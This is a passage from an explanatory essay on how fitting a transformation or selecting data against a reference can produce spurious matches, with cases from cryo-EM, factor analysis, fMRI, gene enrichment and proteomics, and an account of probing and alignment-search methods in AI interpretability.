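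Real data usually contain some signal, but Yin and Ling show that a weak signal barely pulls the average away from the template. They assume that the template's rank (the number of dimensions it fills) is at least the number of dimensions in each observation. Adding a signal of strength $\eta$ to the noise then changes the expected output only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. Effects proportional to $\eta$ cancel because reversing the sign of an observation also reverses the fitted transformation, which leaves the aligned observation the same. This cancellation isn't guaranteed if the template has a lower rank.

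The sign-flip example shows how little information the flipped average contains about the true mean. If the true mean of the numbers is 0.1 instead of 0, the flipped average rises from 0.798 to 0.802. It rises to the same value if the true mean is −0.1, the opposite of the template, or if the numbers are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1.005. A researcher looking at the average could hardly tell these cases apart, even with unlimited data.

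Template alignment works when the signal is strong. Sonday, Singer and Kevrekidis (2011), in *Noisy dynamic simulations in the presence of symmetry*, expect it to succeed if the data contain little noise, the researcher knows in advance a template with one clear best fit, and that template remains suitable as new data arrive. Cryo-EM images are usually noisy because microscopists must keep the electron dose low to avoid damaging the protein.

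### Selecting noise that resembles the template

Microscopists have to find images of a protein before they can align them. A micrograph is a large picture that may contain hundreds of copies of the protein, each hard to see against the noise. In template matching, software compares every patch of the micrograph with reference images and keeps the patches whose agreement exceeds a threshold $T$. This step, called particle picking, introduces bias even without later alignment.

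Alignment keeps and changes every observation, while selection discards most observations and leaves the rest unchanged. Selection can still bias an average. If a researcher draws standard normal numbers and keeps only those above 2, the kept numbers average 2.37 instead of 0. Discarding the other numbers causes all of this bias.

Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory (2026), in *Structure from Noise*, prove that selection can reproduce templates more faithfully than alignment does. In their setup, a researcher picks the patches of pure noise that match any of several templates above a threshold $T$, pools them, and sorts them into as many classes as there were templates. If the noise is white, the class averages divided by $T$ converge to the templates as first the number of candidate patches and then $T$ go to infinity. If the noise is correlated between pixels, they converge to filtered versions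 of the templates. A stricter threshold therefore lets fewer noise patches through, but the ones that pass look more like the template.

They reproduced the effect with RELION, a standard cryo-EM program. From 1,000 micrographs of pure noise, they picked 200,000 patches using 20 views of a ribosome, the molecule that builds proteins in cells, as templates. RELION then sorted the patches without a template, starting from random averages, and produced images that closely resembled the ribosome views. The same procedure with the enzyme beta-galactosidase produced images of that enzyme.

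Balanov and colleagues also tested micrographs that contained real particles, with 200 copies of beta-galactosidase in each under heavy noise. When they picked particles using views of that enzyme as templates, the reconstructed structure had a correlation of 0.69 with the true one. Using ribosome views instead lowered the correlation to 0.59 and produced a hybrid with features of both molecules. They chose a very different template to make the error visible, and point out that a template close to the real structure may be more dangerous because its influence is harder to notice.

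The problem persists when a neural network replaces the templates. When given pure noise, Topaz, a widely used picking network, selected patches that averaged to a faint round blob, whereas patches chosen at random averaged to nearly nothing. After the researchers retrained Topaz on ribosome images and applied it to the beta-galactosidase micrographs, ribosome-like features appeared in the reconstruction. The reconstruction's correlation with the true enzyme was 0.08, compared with 0.24 after training on the right molecule.

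### The 2013 dispute over an HIV protein

In 2013, Einstein from noise became central to a public argument about a published structure. *Molecular architecture of the uncleaved HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (Mao, Castillo-Menendez and colleagues, 2013) presented the shape of the three-part protein complex on HIV's surface. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published the paper, later printed three critiques and a reply in one issue. According to Balanov and colleagues, the main question was whether the paper's images contained biological information or only noise.

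Henderson (2013), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, explained how picking particles with a template can turn noise into a three-dimensional map that looks meaningful. He described an experimenter who "honestly believes" that the recorded images show the particle, and warned that the danger is greatest for smaller structures. Marin van Heel demonstrated the effect on micrographs of random noise in a letter titled "Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise". Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Joseph Sodroski replied to Henderson, van Heel and a third critic, Sriram Subramaniam, and maintained that their structures were valid.

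The critics' demonstration shows that a template-based procedure can produce such a map from empty micrographs, so a map's resemblance to its template is no evidence that the protein was there. The demonstration alone doesn't prove that the disputed micrographs were empty, because a template of roughly the right shape would also find real copies of the protein, and a map made from those would resemble the template too. Deciding between the two explanations requires other evidence, such as details in the map that the template lacked, or a matching map from particles picked without the template.

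### Safeguards in cryo-EM and their limits

In the year of the dispute, Chen, McMullan and colleagues, including Henderson, published *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution in 3D structure determination by single particle electron cryomicroscopy* (2013). They named two accepted ways to prevent overfitting, which means fitting a map to noise.

One safeguard is to split the images into two halves, build a map from each half independently, and compare the maps at each level of detail with a measure called the Fourier shell correlation. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so features that refinement created from noise should differ between the maps. This protects against errors that arise separately in each half, but not against bias from a template that both halves share. In the sign-flip example, two independent halves of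 pure noise would both average about 0.80 and agree almost perfectly.

Balanov and colleagues tested this weakness in *Structure from Noise*. They split micrographs of pure noise into two sets, picked 100,000 patches from each and reconstructed a structure from each set separately, without using a template in the reconstruction. The two structures agreed well when the patches were picked with the same templates or with Topaz, but their agreement was close to zero when the patches were picked at random. Two separately reconstructed halves can therefore agree because of how their patches were picked, even when the data contain only noise.

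The other accepted way is to limit the detail that the software may use to orient each image. If it aligns the images using only coarse features, fine features in the average can't have come from the alignment, but the coarse shape still could have. Blurring the templates used for picking has a similar limit, because picking from noise then reproduces the blurred template. Detail that was absent from the template is therefore much stronger evidence of real signal than agreement with the template's overall outline.

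Chen and colleagues added a way to measure overfitting. They replace the fine detail in the images with noise and repeat the processing. Any agreement between the half-maps at that level of detail must then come from the processing, so it shows how much of the original agreement to discount. The method works with any image-processing procedure. However, it doesn't measure overfitting in the coarse features, which are left in place, and it could miss selection bias if the researcher replaces the detail after picking the patches. The original patches would contain noise selected because it resembled the template. Replacing the detail would remove that resemblance, and the resulting drop in agreement would look like proof of a real signal.

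Other safeguards change how researchers pick or align the images. Picking software can search for blobs of about the right size instead of a specific molecule, although Balanov and colleagues expect this to favour blob-like structure and to become unreliable in very heavy noise. They also suggest setting the threshold to control the false discovery rate, as in a search through features, but this requires a good model of the noise. Some recent methods avoid selection bias in principle by skipping picking and estimating the structure directly from whole micrographs.

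Sonday and colleagues align observations by comparing every pair instead of comparing each one with a template. If the estimated rotations are right, rotating from A to B and then from B to C should equal the rotation from A to C. Their method finds the alignments that best fit the pairwise estimates, and the degree of consistency indicates how far to trust the result. With $M$ observations, it uses $M(M-1)/2$ comparisons instead of $M$. Those comparisons share observations, so their errors may be correlated, but Sonday and colleagues caution that the theory behind the error estimate assumes they are independent.

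### When the same mechanism applies elsewhere

The bound on $\max(a,b)$ also applies to data other than images. The mechanism operates whenever a researcher fits a flexible transformation to data by maximising agreement with a reference, then presents a summary of the same transformed data as evidence for that reference. Two possible transformations are enough, provided their scores can differ. Rotating factors towards a target in psychology and rotating one neural network's activations onto another's both have this form.

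The template reappears only when the same data are used for both alignment and averaging. Yin and Ling point out that if the fitted rotation were independent of the noise in the observation, the expected average would be zero. This independence is hard to achieve in cryo-EM, because each image shows a different copy of the protein in its own unknown orientation, and there is no second image of that copy to check the fit against.

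More data reduce the bias when the researcher fits one transformation to the whole dataset, but not when each observation gets its own. In Einstein from noise, the researcher fits a separate shift to every image, so adding images never shrinks the bias. If the researcher instead fits a single sign flip to all $n$ numbers, the average of pure noise after the flip is about $0.80/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.08 for 100 numbers and 0.008 for 10,000. A shared transformation with many free parameters can still produce a large false agreement, as a linear probe does with coin-flip labels, but the researcher can test it on new observations.

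## The same error in psychology, neuroscience and proteomics

Psychologists encountered the flexible shared transformation in factor analysis, half a century before the argument over the HIV protein. In factor analysis, a researcher gives many people the same tests and explains the correlations between their scores by a few underlying factors, such as verbal ability. Each test has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the test depends on that factor. The correlations alone don't determine the loadings, because rotating the factors produces different loadings that reproduce the correlations equally well. The researcher therefore has to choose a rotation on other grounds.

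### Rotating factors towards a hypothesis

One option is to choose the rotation that best fits a theory. *The Procrustes Program* (Hurley and Cattell, 1962) describes software that does this. The user specifies a target pattern of loadings for each hypothesised factor, and the program finds the weighted combination of extracted factors that comes closest to it by least squares. Hurley and Cattell named the program after the figure in Greek myth who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit his bed, and warned that it could make almost any data fit almost any hypothesis.

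Horn (1967) tested the warning in *On Subjectivity in Factor Analysis* by factoring random scores, which contained no real factors, and rotating the result towards a pattern chosen in advance. The rotated loadings resembled the pattern closely enough to be mistaken for evidence of it.

The reason can be calculated from Tucker's congruence coefficient, the usual score for comparing two factors. *A Modified Tucker's Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching* (Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the cosine between two columns of loadings. With $p$ tests, each column is a direction in $p$ dimensions, and $k$ extracted factors span a $k$-dimensional subspace. The program may combine the factors freely, so its best match is the point in the subspace nearest to the target. If the scores are random, the subspace has a random orientation and captures on average a share $k/p$ of the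 target's squared length. The typical congruence is therefore about $\sqrt{k/p}$.

Hurley and Cattell's program allows the rotated factors to correlate. The stricter orthogonal version applies a single rotation to all the factors and keeps them perpendicular. Yin and Ling give the total agreement that such a fit produces from pure noise as the expected sum of the singular values of the noise multiplied by the template. For a target whose factors are equally strong and perpendicular, this is roughly $0.85\sqrt{k/p}$ per factor. The values below follow from these two formulas.

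| Tests $p$ | Factors $k$ | Chance congruence, free combination | Chance congruence, orthogonal rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 30 | 5 | 0.41 | 0.3 |
| 240 | 5 | 0.14 | 0.1 |

Having more tests per factor reduces spurious matches more than keeping the factors perpendicular does. With two tests per factor, noise alone produces a match that looks reasonably good, while with 48 it produces almost no match.

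Horn and Knapp (1973) later ran the reverse experiment in *On the Subjective Character of the Empirical Base of Guilford's Structure-of-Intellect Model*. J. P. Guilford had used rotation towards a target to support a theory that divided intelligence into more than a hundred separate abilities. Horn and Knapp rotated data from his studies towards randomly generated targets, and these random theories received support comparable to Guilford's own. This version is harder to dismiss than the one with random scores, because real test scores do contain structure. Even if the data had reflected many genuine abilities, the fit would still not have been evidence for Guilford's list over an arbitrary one.

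### Chance levels for the congruence coefficient

After psychologists learned that rotated noise could score well, Korth and Tucker (1975) measured how well in *The Distribution of Chance Congruence Coefficients from Simulated Data*. They simulated pairs of unrelated factor patterns, matched them by a method that Tucker had devised, and tabulated the resulting congruence. Their tables cover only some combinations of tests and factors. The results were regular enough that Korth and Tucker suspected a general formula, but they did not find one.

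Later researchers often used a single cut-off instead. *The Main Dimensions of Sport Personality Traits* takes its cut-off of 0.75 from earlier work that compared real coefficients with 1,000 randomly generated ones, and notes that a simulation study had arrived at 0.73. The sport study randomly split its sample in two, extracted between two and eight components from each half, and aligned the halves by orthogonal Procrustes rotation. Only the two- and four-component solutions exceeded 0.75 on every component. The three-, five- and six-component solutions each had one component that fell short, so the cut-off rejected structure that a researcher might otherwise have named and published.

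A fixed cut-off doesn't account for changes in the congruence expected by chance. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* points out that the number of items and factors may change the expected congruence, as in the table above. The signs of the loadings also matter, because the coefficient doesn't subtract the mean. If two factors have unrelated loadings spread evenly between 0 and 1, their congruence is still about 0.75 because all the loadings are positive, and they would pass the cut-off about half the time.

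Many psychologists now use stricter thresholds. *On Great Ape Personality Structure*, a critique of a 2026 study of apes, recommends orthogonal Procrustes rotation to avoid overfitting. It counts coefficients of 0.85 to 0.94 as fair similarity and 0.95 or more as equality. With 30 tests and five factors, chance alone produces values far below these, unless all the loadings share a sign. The critique treats the method as a test of whether loadings have similar sizes in different samples. The primer says the method can't establish this, because single items may differ substantially even when the overall coefficient is high. It recommends inspecting the differences between target and rotated loadings one by one, which seems right whichever source defines the method better.

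### The dead salmon

Brain imaging produced the best-known false match, which arose from a large number of comparisons, without rotation or a template. In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 15 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Each photograph was shown for ten seconds, followed by twelve seconds of rest. The scanner recorded a signal over time in each voxel, a small cube of tissue. The researchers then looked for voxels whose signal rose and fell with the photographs. The voxels were the equivalent of a network's candidate features, and the schedule of photographs was the reference.

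Bennett and colleagues used a common threshold at the time, counting a voxel as active if its p-value was below 0.001, without correction for the number of tests, and it belonged to a group of at least three active neighbours. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and some of them formed a cluster inside the fish's brain cavity. They then repeated the analysis with one correction that controlled the false discovery rate and another that controlled the chance of any false match. No voxels passed with either correction, even when they relaxed the permitted error rate to 25%.

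At a threshold of 0.001, unrelated voxels should give about eight false matches, and the salmon gave 16. The excess is unsurprising because neighbouring voxels have similar noise, so their false matches cluster, as they do among correlated features. The requirement of three neighbours protects less than it appears to, because it relies on the mistaken assumption that false matches in neighbouring voxels are independent.

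The salmon scan illustrated a statistical principle that was already known. By 2009, corrections for multiple tests were standard software options, and most published studies used them. But by Bennett and colleagues' count, between about a quarter and two fifths of the 2008 papers in several leading journals reported results without correction. The scan made skipping correction embarrassing, and correction became the norm.

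Correcting for the number of tests does not help enough if the p-values themselves are wrong. In *Cluster Failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) analysed scans of 499 healthy people at rest as though they had been performing tasks, so any group difference was a false match. Common software packages were supposed to limit the chance of a false cluster to 5%, but in some settings it reached 70%. Their test for whether a cluster was too large to be due to chance relied on an assumption about how quickly the similarity between voxels fades with distance, and in real scans it fades more slowly than assumed. A permutation test did much better because it shuffles people between groups but leaves each person's scan intact, which preserves the actual similarity between voxels.

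### Brain maps and gene categories

When the observations are places in one brain map, there are no people to shuffle. Researchers with a map of some property of the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex, often want to know which genes might explain it. They compare the map with an atlas of gene activity in three steps:

1. They correlate the map with each gene's activity across brain regions, which gives every gene a score.
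2. They average the scores within each category of the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue that groups genes by function.
3. They compare each category's average with the averages of random sets of equally many genes.

A category that beats the random sets is "enriched", and the researcher reports that the property is related to, say, signalling between neurons.

In *Overcoming False-Positive Gene-Category Enrichment in the Analysis of Spatially Resolved Transcriptomic Brain Atlas Data*, Fulcher, Arnatkevičiūtė and Fornito (2021) tested this procedure on random maps. In both mouse and human atlases, categories matched the random maps on average more than 500 times as often as they should have. Some categories matched much more often than others, and those with the highest false-positive rates tended to be the ones that published studies had reported most often. This suggests that the bias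 affected published results, but it isn't conclusive, since genes that work together in the brain could both have similar activity patterns and be truly related to many brain properties.

They traced the false matches to two causes. One is that genes in a category tend to rise and fall together across the brain, while genes in a random set mostly don't. If a category has $m$ genes whose scores have an average correlation $r$, the variance of the category's average score is $1+(m-1)r$ times what it would be for independent genes. With 100 genes and a correlation of 0.2, that factor is about 21, so the 100 genes provide only about as much evidence as five independent ones. Chance scores then spread 4.6 times as widely as the scores of random sets, and a score with p = 0.001 against the random sets would occur in nearly half of all random maps.

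The other cause is spatial smoothness. Nearby brain regions tend to have similar gene activity, and most brain maps are smooth too. Two unrelated smooth maps can easily match over large areas, for instance because both happen to increase from the back of the brain to the front.

Shuffling the map's values among the regions, instead of shuffling genes, and recomputing the match deals with the first cause, because the category's genes stay together. But it destroys the map's smoothness, so a smooth map is compared with speckled ones. As an extreme example, suppose two maps of 200 regions are divided into the same ten patches, and the 20 regions in each patch share one value. Each map then contains only ten independent numbers. After shuffling, the correlation between unrelated maps exceeds 0.14 in either direction about 5% of the time, so the researcher uses 0.14 as the threshold. Without shuffling,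 about 70% of pairs of unrelated patchy maps exceed it.

A spatial null map corrects this because it has a random layout but is as smooth as the original. For the cortex, researchers can project the map onto a sphere, rotate the sphere by a random angle and read off the values at their new locations. Neighbouring values stay together, but the map no longer lines up with the gene atlas. This "spin test" needs a surface that can be rotated, so it doesn't suit structures deep in the brain. Another method shuffles the map, then smooths it until values a given distance apart differ as much as they do in the original. Fulcher and colleagues generate many random maps, calculate a category's score for each, and compare the category's real score with its own chance distribution. A category whose genes have nearly identical activity gets a wide distribution, so it needs a higher score to count as significant.

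Spatial nulls reduce false matches but don't eliminate them. Markello and Misic (2021), in *Comparing Spatial Null Models for Brain Maps*, tested ten published methods and found that those ignoring smoothness gave far too many false positives. The spatial methods were more realistic, but even they exceeded their stated error rates in some analyses. They also test only whether a category fits this map better than it fits random maps that are equally smooth. Several hundred other categories might fit the map just as well, and finding that out requires a comparison between gene sets.

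### Counting decoys in proteomics

Proteomics researchers try to identify the proteins in a sample, and they know in advance that many of their matches will be false. They cut the proteins into short chains called peptides, and a mass spectrometer breaks the peptides up and records the masses of the fragments. Software compares each recorded spectrum with the spectra expected from every peptide in a database and returns the best match. As in concept matching, there is always a best match, even if the true peptide isn't in the database.

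The standard control is to add false entries to the database. Elias and Gygi (2007), in *Target-Decoy Search Strategy for Increased Confidence in Large-Scale Protein Identifications by Mass Spectrometry*, set out the method in the form most laboratories know. For each real sequence (a target), the researcher adds a decoy, usually the same sequence written backwards. The decoy has the same length and building blocks but almost never occurs in nature, so researchers treat any match to it as false. If incorrect matches are equally likely to involve targets and decoys, the number of accepted decoy matches estimates the number of false matches among the accepted targets.

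Suppose a database has 200 real entries and 200 decoys, and 60 real entries and 9 decoys pass some threshold. Then about 9 of the 60 accepted entries, or an estimated 15%, are probably false, though the researcher doesn't know which ones. If 15% is too high, the researcher can lower it with a stricter threshold and use the decoys that still pass to estimate the new share.

This estimate needs no p-values and no formula for chance scores, because the decoys go through the same search as the real entries. Knockoffs, the artificial feature copies used to control false discoveries among SAE features, use the same idea. The estimate is noisy when few decoys pass. With an expected nine false matches on each side, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 4, so the true number of false entries could plausibly be between 1 and 17. The estimate can also be slightly too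 high. If every entry has its own test, only entries that are truly absent from the sample can produce false matches, and fewer than 200 of the real ones are absent. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 11%, provided that all the entries truly present passed.

The method can fail if its equal-chance assumption is wrong. If decoys receive only half as many false matches as real entries do, nine accepted decoys imply 18 false entries, and the false share is 30%. This could happen when a peptide missing from the database closely resembles one that is present, because its spectrum will then match that real entry more readily than any reversed sequence. Researchers can also create the imbalance, for example by deleting implausible decoys or by training the scoring software until it recognises decoys.

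Proteomics researchers have a way to check the assumption. They add real peptides from a species that can't be in the sample to the database the software searches, without marking them as false, and count how many the software accepts. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025) applied this check, called entrapment, to widely used programs in *Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control in Tandem Mass Spectrometry Analysis Using Entrapment*. For an older type of experiment, in which the instrument mostly isolates one peptide at a time, the programs generally kept to their stated error rates. For a newer type, in which the instrument fragments many peptides together, none of the programs did so consistently, so the assumption wasn't safe for this kind of data despite twenty years of routine use.

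### Which controls carry over to concept matching

Correcting for the number of tests needs little change to work on AI features, because matching a feature to a concept is much like matching a voxel's activity to the schedule of photographs shown during a brain scan. The correction removes matches that are no better than chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this the easy case, because some effects are large compared with chance but no larger than those in a randomised network.

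Anyone who fits a rotation or a probe to a language model's activations can also repeat Horn's experiment by running the same fit on random activations, or can keep the real activations and fit them to random targets, as Horn and Knapp did. The psychologists' cut-offs don't carry over, because the chance level depends on the number of dimensions, how flexible the fit is and whether the values share a sign. All three are different in a language model, so a congruence of 0.85, which is strict with 30 tests and five factors, can't be assumed to be strict there.

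The lesson of the gene categories applies well to text. Passages from one document are similar to one another, as neighbouring brain regions are, and SAE features with similar firing patterns are like genes that are active together. Shuffling whole documents instead of single passages works when the documents are otherwise interchangeable, and the same is true of shuffling whole prompts instead of single answers. If half of the documents are court judgments and half are recipes, shuffling across the whole set also removes the difference in vocabulary between the two kinds, and almost any feature that responds to vocabulary will beat the shuffled baseline.

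The full spatial null requires information that text lacks. A brain region has a known position, so a researcher can measure how quickly similarity fades with distance. Words have positions within a document, but there is no comparable measure of how far "legal text" is from "formal text", and no comparable way to rotate the whole space of meanings while preserving its distances. Researchers could measure distance with another language model, but the null would then depend on how that model represents meaning.

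Decoy counting could be the most useful of these methods, but it is also the least certain to work. A researcher could add 200 made-up concepts to a list of 200 real ones, run the usual search and count how many of each pass. Reversing a protein sequence preserves nearly everything that makes a false match likely. Shuffling a concept's labels preserves how common the concept is, but not its tendency to occur in runs and alongside particular words. A real concept can pick up false matches through those words, but a shuffled decoy can't, so the count of decoys would underestimate the errors. Random groups of words with realistic frequencies would make better decoys, although some groups may turn out to be meaningful.

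Even good decoys can estimate errors only where a match is either true or false, as when a spectrum either came from a given peptide or did not. A feature that fires on contracts but not on court judgments is a partial match for "legal text", so the researcher must decide what counts as correct before an error rate is meaningful. Proteomics laboratories can also mix a sample from known proteins and check whether the method recovers them. Nobody has a comparable list of the concepts in a trained language model, so researchers can run the equivalent check only where they have planted the structure themselves.

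## Matches that depend on a fitted map

Interpretability researchers also fit maps, usually by training a probe. Part of the agreement they report may therefore come from the map, as it did when Horn rotated random test scores. A theorem gives the exact capacity of the simplest probe.

### What a linear probe can fit

A linear probe without a constant term multiplies the numbers in an activation by a set of weights and answers "yes" if the total is positive. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings such a probe can reproduce. Take $n$ activations in $d$ dimensions, in general position, which means that no $d$ or fewer of them are linearly dependent. Of all the ways to label them "yes" or "no", the share that the probe can fit without a single mistake is

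$$\frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{k}$$

This is the chance of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ coin flips. For the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, it gives:

| Labelled examples | Share of labellings the probe can fit |
|---|---|
| 2,304 or fewer | 100% |
| 4,400 | 99.9% |
| 4,608 | 50% |
| 4,800 | 0.3% |

With up to 2,304 examples, perfect accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the activations represent the concept. This holds even if the activations have a low effective dimension, because the probe can put very large weights on directions in which they hardly vary. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights during training, makes such solutions less likely.

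Testing on new examples reveals the error. A probe that has fitted coin-flip labels on 2,000 passages will get about half of the next 2,000 right. If a probe for "legal text" gets 95% of new passages right in a balanced test, the activations carry information that correlates with the label. But that information may not be what the researcher had in mind, as with the hospital markings on the chest X-rays.

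### Control tasks and selectivity

Suppose a probe has to predict whether each word in a text is a noun, a verb or some other part of speech. In English, always choosing a word's most common part of speech is right roughly nine times out of ten. A probe can therefore do well on new text if the activations only identify each word, because the probe can learn in training which part of speech to assign to it.

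Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far probes can get in this way. In their control task, every distinct word receives one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. The network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. But since words recur, a probe that has memorised them also scores well on new text. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

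$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

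The larger probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units recovered much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that it makes words easier to recognise.

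Low selectivity shows that a probe could have got a good score by memorising, but doesn't prove that it did. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also objects that the control task is too unlike language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. The paper proposes weakening the representation instead of randomising the labels, for example by replacing each activation with one that depends only on the word.

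*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity contradicted other evidence. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74.48% on random tags. That was only 19.8 points below its score on real tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. Memorising thousands of arbitrary tags takes many bits, so this measure can separate real tags from random ones without first tuning the size of the probe.

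Recent papers still use selectivity. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies the word-level version to part-of-speech tagging, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, presents high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. That claim is too strong because a control rules out only the shortcuts that still work on its random labels. If a control gave each occurrence of a word its own random tag, no probe could beat chance on new text, so every accurate probe would look selective.

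A control therefore has to be designed for the particular shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning help it recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position, which still lets a probe use position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this control by an average AUROC of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

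### Distributed Alignment Search

Even a selective probe may detect information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction addresses this by changing the activations and observing how the output changes. In this theory, the network and a simpler algorithm are both systems of causes and effects, and the algorithm describes the network if corresponding changes to each have corresponding results. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for interpretability, which must avoid "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings.

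Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, is the usual way to look for such a correspondence. Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model adds two-digit numbers using a carry variable, which is 1 if the last digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The test then has six steps:

1. The researcher chooses a layer and a token position, and decides how many dimensions the variable may occupy, say one.
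2. The researcher picks a base input, such as 27 + 64, which needs a carry, and a source input, such as 18 + 11, which doesn't.
3. The algorithm supplies a prediction. With the source's carry value, 27 + 64 should come out as 81 instead of 91.
4. The network runs on both inputs. The researcher rotates the two activations into new coordinates, overwrites the first coordinate of the base with that of the source, rotates back and lets the network finish.
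5. Training repeats this over many pairs and adjusts the rotation, but not the network, until the outputs agree with the predictions as often as possible.
6. The researcher measures how often they agree on new pairs. This score is the interchange intervention accuracy.

With one dimension, the swap has a simple form. If $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction that the rotation has picked out, with length 1, the base activation $\mathbf{h}_b$ becomes

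$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b\rangle\,\mathbf{v}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_s$ is the source activation. The swap measures how far the two activations differ along $\mathbf{v}$ and moves the base by that amount along the same direction.

This test is harder to pass than a probe's, because the network's own later layers have to produce the answer. The rotation in DAS is also scored on the network's behaviour rather than on resemblance to a template, so the Procrustes result about noise doesn't apply directly. But training still selects the map under which the hypothesis's predictions hold most often, so a high score is informative only if a fitted map couldn't also produce one for a false hypothesis.

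### Non-linear maps fit any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation in DAS gives way to an arbitrary reversible map. They proved that some such map then aligns any network perfectly with any algorithm for the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
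- every output is reachable from every layer;
- the network has enough neurons, suitably arranged, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

If every input has its own activation, each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently flexible map can rearrange these activations so that each swap yields one that the later layers turn into the algorithm's answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only converts the result into an output.

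Sutter and colleagues went beyond the theorem in their experiments by including networks that can't do the task. In indirect object identification, a sentence mentions two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. They tested it on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a small reversible network as the map. Accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model began to master the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, including before the first step.

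They also trained a small network to say whether two pairs of number lists agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. How well two hypothesised algorithms matched the network in each layer depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, the match got much worse in the third layer, which would suggest to a researcher that the relevant variables are easier to find in earlier layers. With non-linear maps, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The most flexible map still gave a match of over 80% when the network had random weights.

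The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it. Accuracy for a third algorithm, which copies one of the inputs, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, probably because the map network was too small. In the experiment with names, the test pairs were new but used the same names as the training pairs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the two sets, test accuracy was low. Much of the apparent match had therefore come from a map that worked only for names from the training set.

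Linear maps approached perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy followed the model's own progress fairly closely. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but admitted that they couldn't formally justify the intuition. But linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

### Parasite features

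Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can fail in a simpler way. They start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, and imagine adding one neuron that records whether the subject is male or female. Nothing later in the network reads this neuron, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is singular or plural.

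A general linear map may measure a difference along one direction, $\mathbf{r}$, and move the base along another, $\mathbf{w}$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h}_b + \langle \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{h}_s - \mathbf{h}_b\rangle\,\mathbf{w}$$

The only condition is that $\langle \mathbf{r}, \mathbf{w}\rangle = 1$. Suppose that male and female subjects lie at −1 and +1 along a gender direction $\mathbf{g}$, and that adding $5\,\mathbf{n}$, where $\mathbf{n}$ is perpendicular to $\mathbf{g}$, turns "is" into "are". The map can use $\mathbf{r} = \mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{w} = \mathbf{g} + 2.5\,\mathbf{n}$. Swapping a female source into a male base then adds $2\mathbf{g} + 5\mathbf{n}$, and the verb becomes plural. The network contains both directions, but the connection between them exists only in the map. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

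Rotations are safer because they measure and move along the same direction. In the example, the largest push a rotation can give along $\mathbf{n}$ is 1, using a direction halfway between $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{n}$. In general, the push can't exceed half the gap between the two groups, unless they already differ along $\mathbf{n}$. A rotation could still flip the verb if the groups were 10 apart instead of 2. *Parasite Features* proves versions of the result for both kinds of map, with stricter conditions for rotations. Both versions require the activations within each group to lie close together, because otherwise swaps between two male subjects would also change the verb.

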